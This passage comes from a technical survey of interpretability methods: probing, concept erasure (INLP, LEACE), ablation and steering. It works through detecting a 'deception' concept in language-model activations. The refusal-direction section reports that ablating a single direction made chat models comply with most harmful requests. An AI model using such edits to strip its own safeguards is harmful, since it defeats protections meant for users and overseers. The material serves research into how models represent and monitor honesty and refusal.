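In the last case, an ordinary transfer test would suggest that the model had no representation of the concept, even though a probe given the context could detect it with 96.4% accuracy. The swap cost distinguishes this case from the first, where the contexts differ in ways unrelated to the concept.

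Karlekar and colleagues didn't measure how much swapping residuals reduces accuracy for real concepts, where the result may be harder to interpret. On Ministral, the combined score was only 6.1% accurate even with the correct residuals, so a swap there would mostly show the effect of replacing one misleading clue with another.

For toxicity, the third concept they tested, the contexts were the groups that a statement was about, such as women or Mexican people. In GPT-2's ninth layer, on a test with equal numbers of statements about eight groups, the combined score was 68.0% accurate and the shared score 61.5%. This gap could mean that the model encodes toxicity somewhat differently for each group, or that each residual learned the stereotypes about its group. At layer 11, the gap was only one percentage point. The shared direction also generalised to five groups absent from training, where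 it had the highest average accuracy in all three models and layers they tried.

### What the context labels contribute

CARE needs a context label for every training example, and for every test example if the researcher uses the combined score. Karlekar and colleagues tested how much errors in these labels matter by flipping some of them at random in the singular-or-plural task. When they flipped half, the labels no longer contained information about the context. The residuals changed a lot, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of only 0.243 on Ministral. But the shared score's accuracy on the reversed test fell only from 77.6% to 75.0% on Ministral, and on GPT-2 it rose from 83.5% to 88.0%.

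They take this to show that the shared direction is stable. It also suggests that the context labels are not why the shared direction does better than logistic regression on this task. In the reversed test, logistic regression was 7.2% accurate on Ministral and 19.2% on GPT-2, so CARE was far more accurate even with random labels. Most of that advantage probably comes from some other part of the method, such as the fixed length of its directions.

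CARE can move a cue out of the shared direction only if the cue's relation to the concept differs between the contexts that the researcher labelled. If deceptive speakers sound evasive in the excuses, the invoices and every other context, evasiveness helps predict deception everywhere and becomes part of the shared direction. To separate the two, the researcher would need data that includes evasive but honest speakers and plain-spoken liars, which better context labels wouldn't provide.

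## What removing a direction shows

A direction that detects a concept in many situations may still have no effect on what the model does. Ablation can test whether the model uses the direction. As before, it replaces an activation h with h − (w·h)w, where w is the direction scaled to length 1.

Consider again the model that has only ingredients, with h = a·u + b·v, where a records whether a statement is false and b whether the speaker aims to mislead. The best deception probe reads along u + v. Scaling that direction to length 1 and removing it leaves

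h′ = ½(a − b)(u − v)

After the ablation, deceptive statements and truths told in good faith have the same activation, zero. A later layer that has to distinguish them, for example to answer a question about lying, will fail. This model has no deception signal, although a researcher might conclude from the failure that the ablation removed one. The ablation damaged the two ingredients. On an even mix of statements, the AUROC of the best linear probe for falsehood drops from 1 to about 0.88.

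### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Removing one probe's direction rarely removes all the information about a label. In the earlier example with two recording channels, the average activations of the two classes differ by (3, 0), but the best probe has direction (1, 2). With normally distributed noise and equally common classes, that probe is right 99% of the time. Removing its direction only reduces the difference between the averages to (2.4, −1.2), and a new probe can still be right 90% of the time.

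Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), described in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), therefore repeats the removal. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the label, removes the directions it uses, and trains a new classifier on the result, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. The number of directions removed can differ from the number of signals in the model. In the two-channel example, INLP would remove both dimensions even though there is only one signal.

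LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and coauthors introduced in 2023, needs no repetition. Once the average activation is the same with and without the concept, a linear probe trained with a standard loss can do no better than a constant guess. For a yes-or-no label, LEACE equalises the averages with

h′ = h − [f·(h − μ) / (f·d)] d, where f = Cov(h)⁻¹d

Here μ is the average of all activations and d is the difference in means. f is the filter from earlier and d is the pattern, so LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts the pattern. Of all the linear edits that equalise the means, LEACE changes the activations least. In the two-channel example, it does not change the second channel, which contained no signal.

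Both methods leave information that only a nonlinear probe can read. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) evaluates methods that try to remove this information too, and describes a trade-off between erasing the concept and keeping the activations useful. The trade-off is severe for a derived concept. A nonlinear probe can compute deception from any activation that still contains both falsehood and intent, so erasing deception completely requires removing information about falsehood or intent.

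### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model with 768 numbers per activation, just before it predicted each word. They then measured how this changed its predictions, a method they call amnesic probing. With intact activations, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The last three columns of the table give its accuracy after each intervention.

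| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property removed, label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
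| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries well, yet removing the information about them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses this information at an earlier layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal.

Removing an equal number of random directions controls for general damage. This control matters most for grammatical relations, where INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions. Random removal was nearly as destructive, so most of the drop is not specific to grammar. The result for coarse parts of speech is much more convincing. But random directions can be too lenient a control if the activations vary less along them than along the directions a probe picks. A fairer comparison would remove directions that predict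 an unrelated label and account for as much of the variation.

The last column controls for information correlated with the label, which erasing the label also removes. Elazar and colleagues gave the true label back to the model as extra numbers and retrained the final step. For parts of speech, accuracy recovered, so losing the label is enough to explain the drop. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only partly, which suggests that the erasure also removed other information. This control tends to overstate recovery, because the same retraining with labels improved accuracy by three to four points even when nothing had been erased.

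### The two-way test

Separating a derived concept from its ingredients takes two ablations. Suppose the model has a deception signal of its own:

h = a·u + b·v + κ·c·w

where c is +1 for deceptive statements and −1 for all others. The researcher removes the ingredients and asks whether a probe can still read deception and whether the model still acts on it. Then, starting again from intact activations, the researcher removes the leftover component along w and asks whether the ingredients survive while behaviour that depends on deception fails.

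The obvious way to remove the ingredients also damages the concept. On an even mix of statements, the average activation for false statements minus the average for true ones is 2u + κw, because half of the false statements are deceptive and none of the true ones are. If the researcher erases both labels with LEACE, what remains is

h′ = ½κ(ab − 1)w

and deceptive statements once more have the same activation as truths told in good faith. The best AUROC for deception drops to about 0.83, even though the model had a perfect signal for it.

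A better way to find the direction for falsehood is to compare honest mistakes with truths told in good faith. Neither is deceptive, so the difference is exactly 2u. Comparing misleading truths with truths told in good faith likewise gives 2v. Projecting out u and v then leaves κ·c·w intact. The researcher has to remove these ingredients after the layer where w first appears, because the model computes deception from them and removing them earlier stops the signal from forming.

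When the researcher removes w instead, a linear probe can still detect deception from the ingredients, so any loss can show up only in the model's behaviour.

| Possibility | After removing u and v | After removing the leftover |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signal | A probe still reads deception, and the model still refuses to mislead and warns about lies | Falsehood and intent stay readable, but refusals, warnings and answers about honesty all get worse |
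| Ingredients only | No probe reads deception, and behaviour that needs either ingredient fails | Nothing changes, because the leftover is noise or an unused by-product |
| Task-specific combination | The answer to the current question survives only if the model has already combined the ingredients | That one task fails, and behaviour elsewhere stays the same |
| Related directions | A probe still reads each kind of deception along its own direction | Removing the leftover for false excuses affects excuses much more than invoices |

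The test misses a signal that is a plain sum of ingredients, like the earlier example of danger as severity plus likelihood. No part of such a signal lies outside the ingredient directions, so removing those directions removes all of it. Both ablations then give the results expected under *ingredients only*.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested questions that combine a country with a type of fact, removing the features for each separately. Gemma 2 2B originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. When they removed a group of sparse-autoencoder features for China, the top answers were Madrid (39%) and Warsaw (10%), which are still capitals. When they removed the features for capital cities instead, the top predictions included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai". Each removal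 left the other component largely intact.

The division is partly due to selection, because Deng and colleagues chose the groups whose removal changed the answers in this way. A country and a type of fact can also each occur without the other, which makes them easier to separate than deception and falsehood.

### A composite that survives the loss of a part

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tried something close to the first half of the two-way test on image networks. They asked whether the networks satisfy the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, in which concepts are made of other concepts and cause what a thinker does. Their images fell into 18 classes with invented names, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. A "dax", for example, showed ovals in a horizontal layout with clean outlines. Each class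 was therefore a derived concept with exactly three constitutive ingredients.

The experiment used five networks, each with a linear classifier on its output that named the class with about 98% accuracy. Probes for a single ingredient also worked on classes absent from their training data, and removing one ingredient mostly left the others readable. But the networks failed the causal test. With the layout removed, a classifier should be unable to tell a horizontal class from its vertical counterpart, and should get the layout right only by chance, one time in three. In all five networks, accuracy on the removed ingredient stayed far above chance.

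Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent "dax" as a unit alongside its parts, and that the classifier uses only the unit. The unit would then be a *separate signal*. They also say that the erasure may have failed, which is at least as likely. Their main results come from a single round of INLP, and the two-channel example shows how much information another classifier can still use after one round. Further rounds lowered accuracy on all the ingredients, including those they meant to keep.

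They then looked for the link by comparing layers. Ingredients became readable in earlier layers than whole classes did, as expected if the network builds the class from them. But such a network should also name the class that has rectangles when it mistakes an oval for a rectangle. In most of the networks, mistakes about ingredients and mistakes about classes were largely unrelated until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick point out that this would also happen if the shape was unclear and both classifiers were guessing. They found no causal link from ingredients to classes, but their tools could easily have missed one.

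### General and specific truth directions

Erasure can also show how much the directions for different kinds of cases have in common. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added a set of sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's, and a set in which the user asks for a dishonest character, so a true statement goes against the request. Probes transferred well among the five types but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two added sets. A probe trained on all seven kinds of data did well on each of them.

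Ying and colleagues applied INLP in stages to separate general from specific directions. They first removed directions found by training on all the datasets together. The first of these had an accuracy ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a dataset about insider trading. Next they removed directions that only some of the datasets shared. New probes could still detect truth within a single dataset, but most did no better than chance on the others.

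Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time. Probes for the erased type fell to chance accuracy, while newly trained probes for the other types stayed as accurate as before on their own data. But those probes now transferred to some types and failed on others. The researchers fitted a model to these results, and it gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets, rather than to a direction shared by all of them.

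This looks like *related directions*, but the effects of erasure were measured only with probes, which leaves open what the model uses. A direction that works on every dataset may not be a shared signal. If the model stored truth along a different direction eᵢ for each dataset, a probe along their sum, e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …, would work on all of them.

Ying and colleagues suggest this explanation for the results of a behavioural test in which they added directions to a smaller model, Llama-8B, instead of removing them. They measured the difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Adding the specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and adding the general one reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and factual questions favour directions learned from factual data. Still, these results are not evidence that the model relies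 on the general direction to answer truthfully.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report the best-known ablation of a concept direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions. They then used separate examples to choose the direction whose removal most reduced refusal. Removing it also had to leave responses to harmless instructions nearly unchanged, and adding it had to induce refusal.

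Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer and token. The models had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions, but after the removal they often complied. The researchers also built the same ablation into the models' weights and tested it on 159 harmful requests. The share of successful attacks rose from 7.0% to 79.2% on Qwen 7B. On Llama-2 7B, it rose from zero to 22.6% with the default instructions that precede a conversation, and reached 79.9% without them.

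Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction did little general damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently across models, by 2.3 points for Llama-3 70B. They think this may be because its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to what models refuse to answer.

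The experiment is strong evidence that refusal depends on something along the direction, but it doesn't show what that something is. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic and danger as well as in whether the model is about to refuse, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger". Removing a weighted sum of ingredients could have the same effect.

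*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks one small model's refusal direction into sparse-autoencoder features and finds that only one carries the causal effect. That feature produces the word "As", which opens the model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues had tried to avoid directions of this kind by excluding the last fifth of the layers.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they used gradient descent to search for directions whose removal stops refusal. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and mixtures of these with positive weights also worked. Perpendicular directions were not necessarily independent, because removing one could weaken another in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that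 could each be removed without changing the others' strength at any layer, and found several.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these independent directions together stopped refusal more often than removing the difference in means. This suggests refusal has several partly separate causes. But Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions to turn the same refusals into the same answers, and they note that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

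*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of unclear questions and of tasks the model can't do. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows how many refusals disappeared when Joad and colleagues removed a single direction and tested the models on a pool of prompts from all 11 kinds.

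| Model | Direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from a mixture of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 81% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core, as in *related directions*. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because removing the main safety direction ended only 1.8% of refusals on Gemma. That is hard to reconcile with their report that removing it made refusals of unsafe requests collapse.

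### Compensation and abnormal activations

An ablation may change nothing because another part of the model takes over. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) identifies, in each of four models, a small set of components that is enough to steer refusal. In two of the models, steering only the components outside that set still produced 17.8% and 34.6% of the full effect, so those models seem to carry the refusal signal in more than one place. Joad and colleagues also cite Prakash and coauthors, who found "hydra" features for refusal that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed.

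A researcher can check for compensation by looking for the concept again at each later layer and removing it wherever it returns, or by removing it at every layer from the start. For deception, the researcher should recompute the factorial contrast, rather than train an ordinary probe, to see whether the leftover has returned.

An ablation may also change behaviour merely because it creates activations that the model never normally has. Suppose the component along w is about 6 when the concept is present and 4 when it is absent. Setting it to zero doesn't make the concept neutral, but puts the activation far outside its usual range. The remedy is to set the component to its average, m, which is 5 if both cases are equally common:

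h′ = h − (w·h)w + m·w

LEACE subtracts only deviations from the average, so it leaves the component at its average value. Another option is to copy the component from a randomly chosen example, so that every value is one the model produces.

Neither remedy makes the whole activation normal, because a statement that the model represents as false and misleading, but not as deceptive, may never occur naturally. The researcher can at least make the same change to statements with each of the four combinations of ingredients. If the behaviour of interest changes for deceptive statements and hardly at all for the other three combinations, general disruption is a poor explanation. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a similar check on a toy network trained to suppress one of two overlapping features. It separately tests inputs that contain one feature, the other, both or neither.

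Measuring sensitivity avoids large changes to the activations, because the gradient describes the effect of very small ones. Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the gradient of a model's prediction loss lies along a concept's directions, and compared this with random directions and with the directions of a probe trained on random labels. For several concepts, this sensitivity peaked early in training and then declined, while probes could still decode the concept well. But a gradient can miss a concept that affects the output only when its signal crosses a threshold. A full ablation would reveal that effect.

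## What adding a direction shows

Steering tests whether adding more of a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. If a model has a separate signal for deception, adding it to the activations for an honest statement should make the later layers process that statement as deceptive.

### How to steer, and what to compare it with

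The researcher first picks a direction, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the usual methods for finding one. The simplest subtracts the activation for one prompt from the activation for a contrasting prompt. Contrastive activation addition averages such differences over many pairs, which gives the difference in means. Representation engineering instead takes the first principal component of the differences. The researcher also picks a layer and the tokens at which to add the direction, such as one prompt token or every token the model generates.

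Next comes the strength. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scale it to the length of the activation:

h′ = h + a‖h‖w

where w has length 1 and a is the strength. The researcher then scores the behaviour, for example by how much the log-odds of a deceptive answer rise. One strength is not enough. Joad and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of refusal had nearly identical effects at high strength, where refusal levels off, but different effects at moderate strength.

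Any strong push changes what a model writes, so the result needs a comparison with random directions. Giving every direction the same length isn't fair, because models are more sensitive along some directions than others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at an equal side effect, which they measure on neutral sentences:

K = average of KL(p ‖ p′)

Here p and p′ are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they are the same and increases as they differ more.

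One of their experiments steered three models towards "unknown", the average difference between factual questions that a model failed in all six attempts and questions it got right at least once. Among wrong answers that the model seldom repeated, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction used as a control. Steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors on questions that the model had sometimes got right, but random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These corrections alone therefore don't show that steering recovered knowledge.

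### Why success is ambiguous

A random direction can't rule out the main alternative, which is that the researcher has pushed a mixture of ingredients. In the model with only two ingredients, the activation for a truth told in good faith is −u − v. Adding 2(u + v) gives

−u − v + 2(u + v) = u + v

which is exactly the activation for a deceptive statement. Whatever the later layers do with deceptive statements, they will now do here, although the model has no deception signal.

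Real models respond to sums of this kind. Beaglehole and colleagues added a weighted sum of the vectors for dishonesty and Shakespearean English to Llama-3.1-8B, and the model gave dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. This does not show that Llama has a dedicated signal for Shakespearean dishonesty.

A direction may also capture the role of a liar. If it comes from contrasting prompts that tell the model to be honest or dishonest, it can include the instruction itself and the manner of a character who lies. Adding it may make the model act like a liar, and a test that only counts false answers can't distinguish this role-play from deception.

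Alternatively, the direction may track how probable the model finds an answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a steering vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. They also trained probes to pick the more probable of two wrong answers. On a science test with Qwen2.5-7B, the answer that these probes scored highest was correct 78% of the time, although they had been trained only on wrong answers. A "correctness" direction could therefore largely track answers that the model already favours. The same worry applies to honesty, because a model's honest answers are often its most probable ones.

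In a task with fixed labels, adding the direction may simply push the model toward one label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. When these models failed on a contradiction, they nearly always answered "entailment". A vector built from the difference between successes and failures therefore also captured the difference between the two labels, and could work by overriding the answer. Possible remedies are balancing the labels among successes and failures, removing the part of the vector that directly promotes the label words, or swapping the labels in the templates.

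### Contaminated steering vectors

The unrelated properties that a difference in means picks up affect steering as well as detection. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this on ten concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from one of five groups of topics. The score of a mean-based steering vector fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306 on the skewed data, where its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. A method that did not use topic labels, but used the variation within and between the concept's classes, scored 0.543.

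Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a warning sign that a researcher could compute before steering. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖d‖² / (variance with the concept + variance without it)

where d is the difference in means and each variance is a total over all dimensions. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which they define as how fast the desired answer gains on the undesired one as the strength increases. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely d matched that direction.

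However, the other features in the artificial data varied independently of the concept. A feature that always accompanies the concept counts as signal. If the concept contributes 2u to the difference d and a villainous tone contributes 2t, where u and t are perpendicular unit vectors and neither contribution varies within a class, then the tone raises ‖d‖² from 4 to 8. This doubles the ratio but lowers the cosine similarity between d and the concept from 1 to 0.71. A high ratio therefore suggests that steering will have a consistent effect, but not that the direction contains only the concept.

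Even a good vector may work on one text and fail on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that this is unavoidable, because a space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to each other, and models have more concepts than that. The change that would add a concept to a text is therefore a sum of overlapping concepts, whose weights differ from text to text. Two vectors equally close to this ideal change can have different effects, depending on which other concepts they contain. Researchers should therefore report how the effect varies between texts as well as its average.

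### Why failure is ambiguous

Steering can also fail with a direction that detects the concept well. In the earlier example with two recording channels, the best probe is the Fisher discriminant, (1, 2). A push of length 1 along it moves the activation by only 0.45 in the direction that separates the class averages, because most of the push goes into the channel without the signal.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the same thing happens in language models. They built a family of directions that runs from a discriminant to the difference in means:

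w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the covariance matters. In the two-channel example, λ = 0 gives (1, 2), λ = 1 gives about (1, 0.26), and a very large λ gives (1, 0), the difference in means. Because activation scale varies widely between models, they express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

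They measured detection and steering across the whole family for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection was usually best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and fell to 0.60–0.89 at the difference in means. The table shows the steering effect as a multiple of that of the difference in means, with the side effect held fixed.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
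|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were. In 55 of those 59, the two ranges of near-best directions didn't overlap, although their rule allowed overlap.

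Much of the gap can be explained by how little the probe end of the family overlaps with the difference in means. Their cosine similarity is only 0.25–0.46, and the side-effect budget allows a push only 1.3–1.5 times as hard at the probe end as along the difference in means. If only the part of the push along the difference in means affects behaviour, steering at the probe end should have about a third to two-thirds of the effect of steering with the difference in means. This calculation predicted where along the family steering would work best in all six main comparisons.

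The exact best steering direction was much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one set of reviews beat the difference in means by 27–56% on another set. But the probe used long extracts from the reviews, while the steering prompts contained only each review's first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The best direction also changed when they rotated the activation instead of adding to it. So a good probe is likely to be a poor choice for steering, but no single steering direction is likely to be best in every setup.

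Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme gap between detection and control in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 on, linear probes separated real from invented with an AUROC of 1, yet the model still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about things that don't exist. Adding the difference in means made it refuse *less* often. As a positive control, they steered the model to stop wrapping its output in a code block. One direction worked on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

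Galeone and colleagues describe the gap as an angle. They built a detection direction from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus confident ones such as "The", and a refusal direction from words such as "cannot" minus words such as "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°, and it was as high as 0.20 in three other models. The researchers interpret this small positive value as a consistent property of language models, but the word lists may partly explain it. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If the vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

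They also rotated the detection direction by 15° towards refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. But they didn't report results for the unrotated direction on those questions. In a smaller test with 20 invented names, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one answer. The increase on new questions may therefore come mostly from the detection direction, which was built from output words and could affect those words directly.

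Adding the difference in means backfired, which is stronger evidence than the angle. Gemma's activations contain the information that a name is unfamiliar, but adding more of the direction that carries it does not make the model refuse. Later layers may not use this information to determine whether the model answers, or they may read it along another direction, since many directions can separate the same two sets of activations. Llama 3.2 1B's two directions were also nearly at right angles, but it refused every question about an invented name, so some information about familiarity affects its refusals.

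### Steering the ingredients separately and together

A more informative experiment steers falsehood alone, the aim to mislead alone, and then both. If S is the change in a behaviour, the joint effect exceeds the sum by

excess = S(u + v) − S(u) − S(v)

Suppose the model warns users about lies because of a deception signal that it forms at layer 15. Adding either ingredient alone at layer 10 should then produce few warnings, and adding both should produce many. Adding both at layer 20 should do little, because the signal has already formed. To produce many warnings there, the researcher would have to add the leftover direction from the factorial test. If the model has only the ingredients and each contributes to warnings separately, the excess (the effect of adding both minus the sum of their separate effects) should be close to zero at both layers. A *task-specific combination* should produce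 an excess for one task and not for others.

The comparison has to be with the sum of the two effects, not the larger one. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing language models for differences between groups, proves that the joint shift can be larger than either part even when the parts don't interact. For example, two shifts of length 1 at right angles add up to a shift of length 1.41.

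The researcher can also push each ingredient up or down and score all four combinations. *PRISM* (2026) did this with instructions to language models that grade text, asking them to give more or less weight to two properties at once. The interaction was

I = (s₊₊ − s₊₋ − s₋₊ + s₋₋)/4

where s₊₋, for example, is the score with more weight on the first property and less on the second. This is the factorial contrast again, applied to behaviour instead of activations. The interactions were about 30% as large as the separate effects with slight wording and 34% with standard wording. *PRISM* notes that these numbers can't distinguish a change in how the model weighs the properties from a curve in how the weights affect the score.

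### How sparse-autoencoder features combine

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well separate effects predict joint ones. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features of a sparse autoencoder and removed random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation alone. They recorded how each removal changed the output, for example the model's preference for the right form of a verb. Then they fitted a sum of 16 separate effects to 256 of these subsets and tested it on 128 others. Their main measure is

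residual = unexplained variance / total variance

The residual is 0 if the sum predicts every subset perfectly. It is one-third for a behaviour that is a pure AND of two features, when all four combinations are equally common.

Across three models and six behaviours, the typical residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, so the separate effects explained over 90% of the variance. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 settings, raising the average correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Adding the same number of randomly chosen third-order terms helped less.

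Ma and colleagues also tested whether the choice of features matters. They rotated the 16 contributions into 16 others that span the same space and have the same total, then repeated the experiment. The autoencoder's own features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.022 with the autoencoder's features and 0.120 with the rotated versions. So how additive a model looks depends partly on how the researcher divides the activation.

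Steering was much less additive than removal. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, spread over layers 12 to 30, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The sum of the features' separate effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.587 to 0.779. Being at different layers may have made the features interact more. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since an answer changes only when one option overtakes another. An experiment that steered falsehood and intent and scored only the final answer could therefore find a combined effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects for reasons unrelated to deception.

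### Excesses from ordinary nonlinearity

Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is zero if the rest of the model is a linear function, plus a constant, of the activations tested. A nonzero residual therefore requires a nonlinear step downstream. Language models have such steps in every layer, and few of them compute a concept. Halving the size of the removed contributions reduced the residual in eight of nine settings, as one would expect if much of it came from smooth curvature.

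The scale of measurement can also produce an excess. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) gives the example of two drugs that act independently. If each blocks half of a process, together they block 75%, not 100%. Their effects add up only on the logarithm of the fraction that remains. Effects on a language model's probabilities behave similarly. Suppose the log-odds of a warning start at −4 and each ingredient adds 2. The probability rises from 1.8% to 11.9% with either ingredient and to 50% with both. The joint rise is 48 points, more than twice the sum of the separate rises, even though the ingredients don't interact on the log-odds scale.

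The opposite error occurs near a ceiling. If the same warning starts at 50%, either ingredient alone raises it to 88% and both together raise it to 98%, so the joint effect is 48 points, while the separate effects sum to 76. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar shortfall when prompts revealed two attributes of a user. In three models, the observed joint effect rose by only 0.39–0.49 for each one-unit increase in the predicted sum. So if the behaviour is already close to its maximum, a joint effect no larger than the sum is weak evidence against a separate signal for deception.

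Pushing one ingredient twice as hard is a useful control. If the behaviour depends on a curved function of the total push, S(2u) − 2S(u) will show a similar excess with no second ingredient. If the behaviour requires both ingredients, more falsehood can't make up for a missing intent to mislead. A second control is to measure the excess for unrelated pairs, such as formality and topic, at strengths where their separate effects are about as large as those of falsehood and intent to mislead. If the original excess is larger than in both controls on the log-odds scale, that is good evidence that the model combines the ingredients. To show that the result is a reusable signal, the researcher would also have to find the excess in several behaviours that depend on deception.

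### Side effects and the inferences that should follow

A steering experiment should also measure side effects on fluency, tone, factual accuracy and refusals of unrelated requests. Bhattarai and Alhanai scored only multiple-choice answers, and warn that a vector that steers well on those might still make free text less fluent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) screens its prompts by requiring that a direction affect its target behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) has a language model name the most prominent concept that steering introduced, then checks whether the answers shift the same way across prompts. A direction for a villainous tone could easily pass this consistency check, so the checks need to include the correlates the researcher suspects.

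Some changes, however, should follow if the concept itself has changed. Suppose a supplier tells a customer that an order has shipped, and a researcher adds a proposed deception direction while the model reads the message. If the model treats the message as deceptive, it should predict that the supplier will avoid giving a tracking number, rate the supplier's next claim as less reliable, and advise the customer to ask for proof. If the direction represents only falsehood, the model should answer that the order hasn't shipped but predict that the supplier will apologise and correct the mistake. If the direction makes the model act like a liar, the model may start giving false answers itself, even to unrelated questions such as what the capital of France is.

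Editing single stones in the Othello network comes close to a test of this kind, because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal after a stone changes. There are no such rules for what follows from a lie, so a researcher has to write down the expected inferences before steering, including which judgements should stay the same.

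## Deception: one concept, several directions, or surface cues

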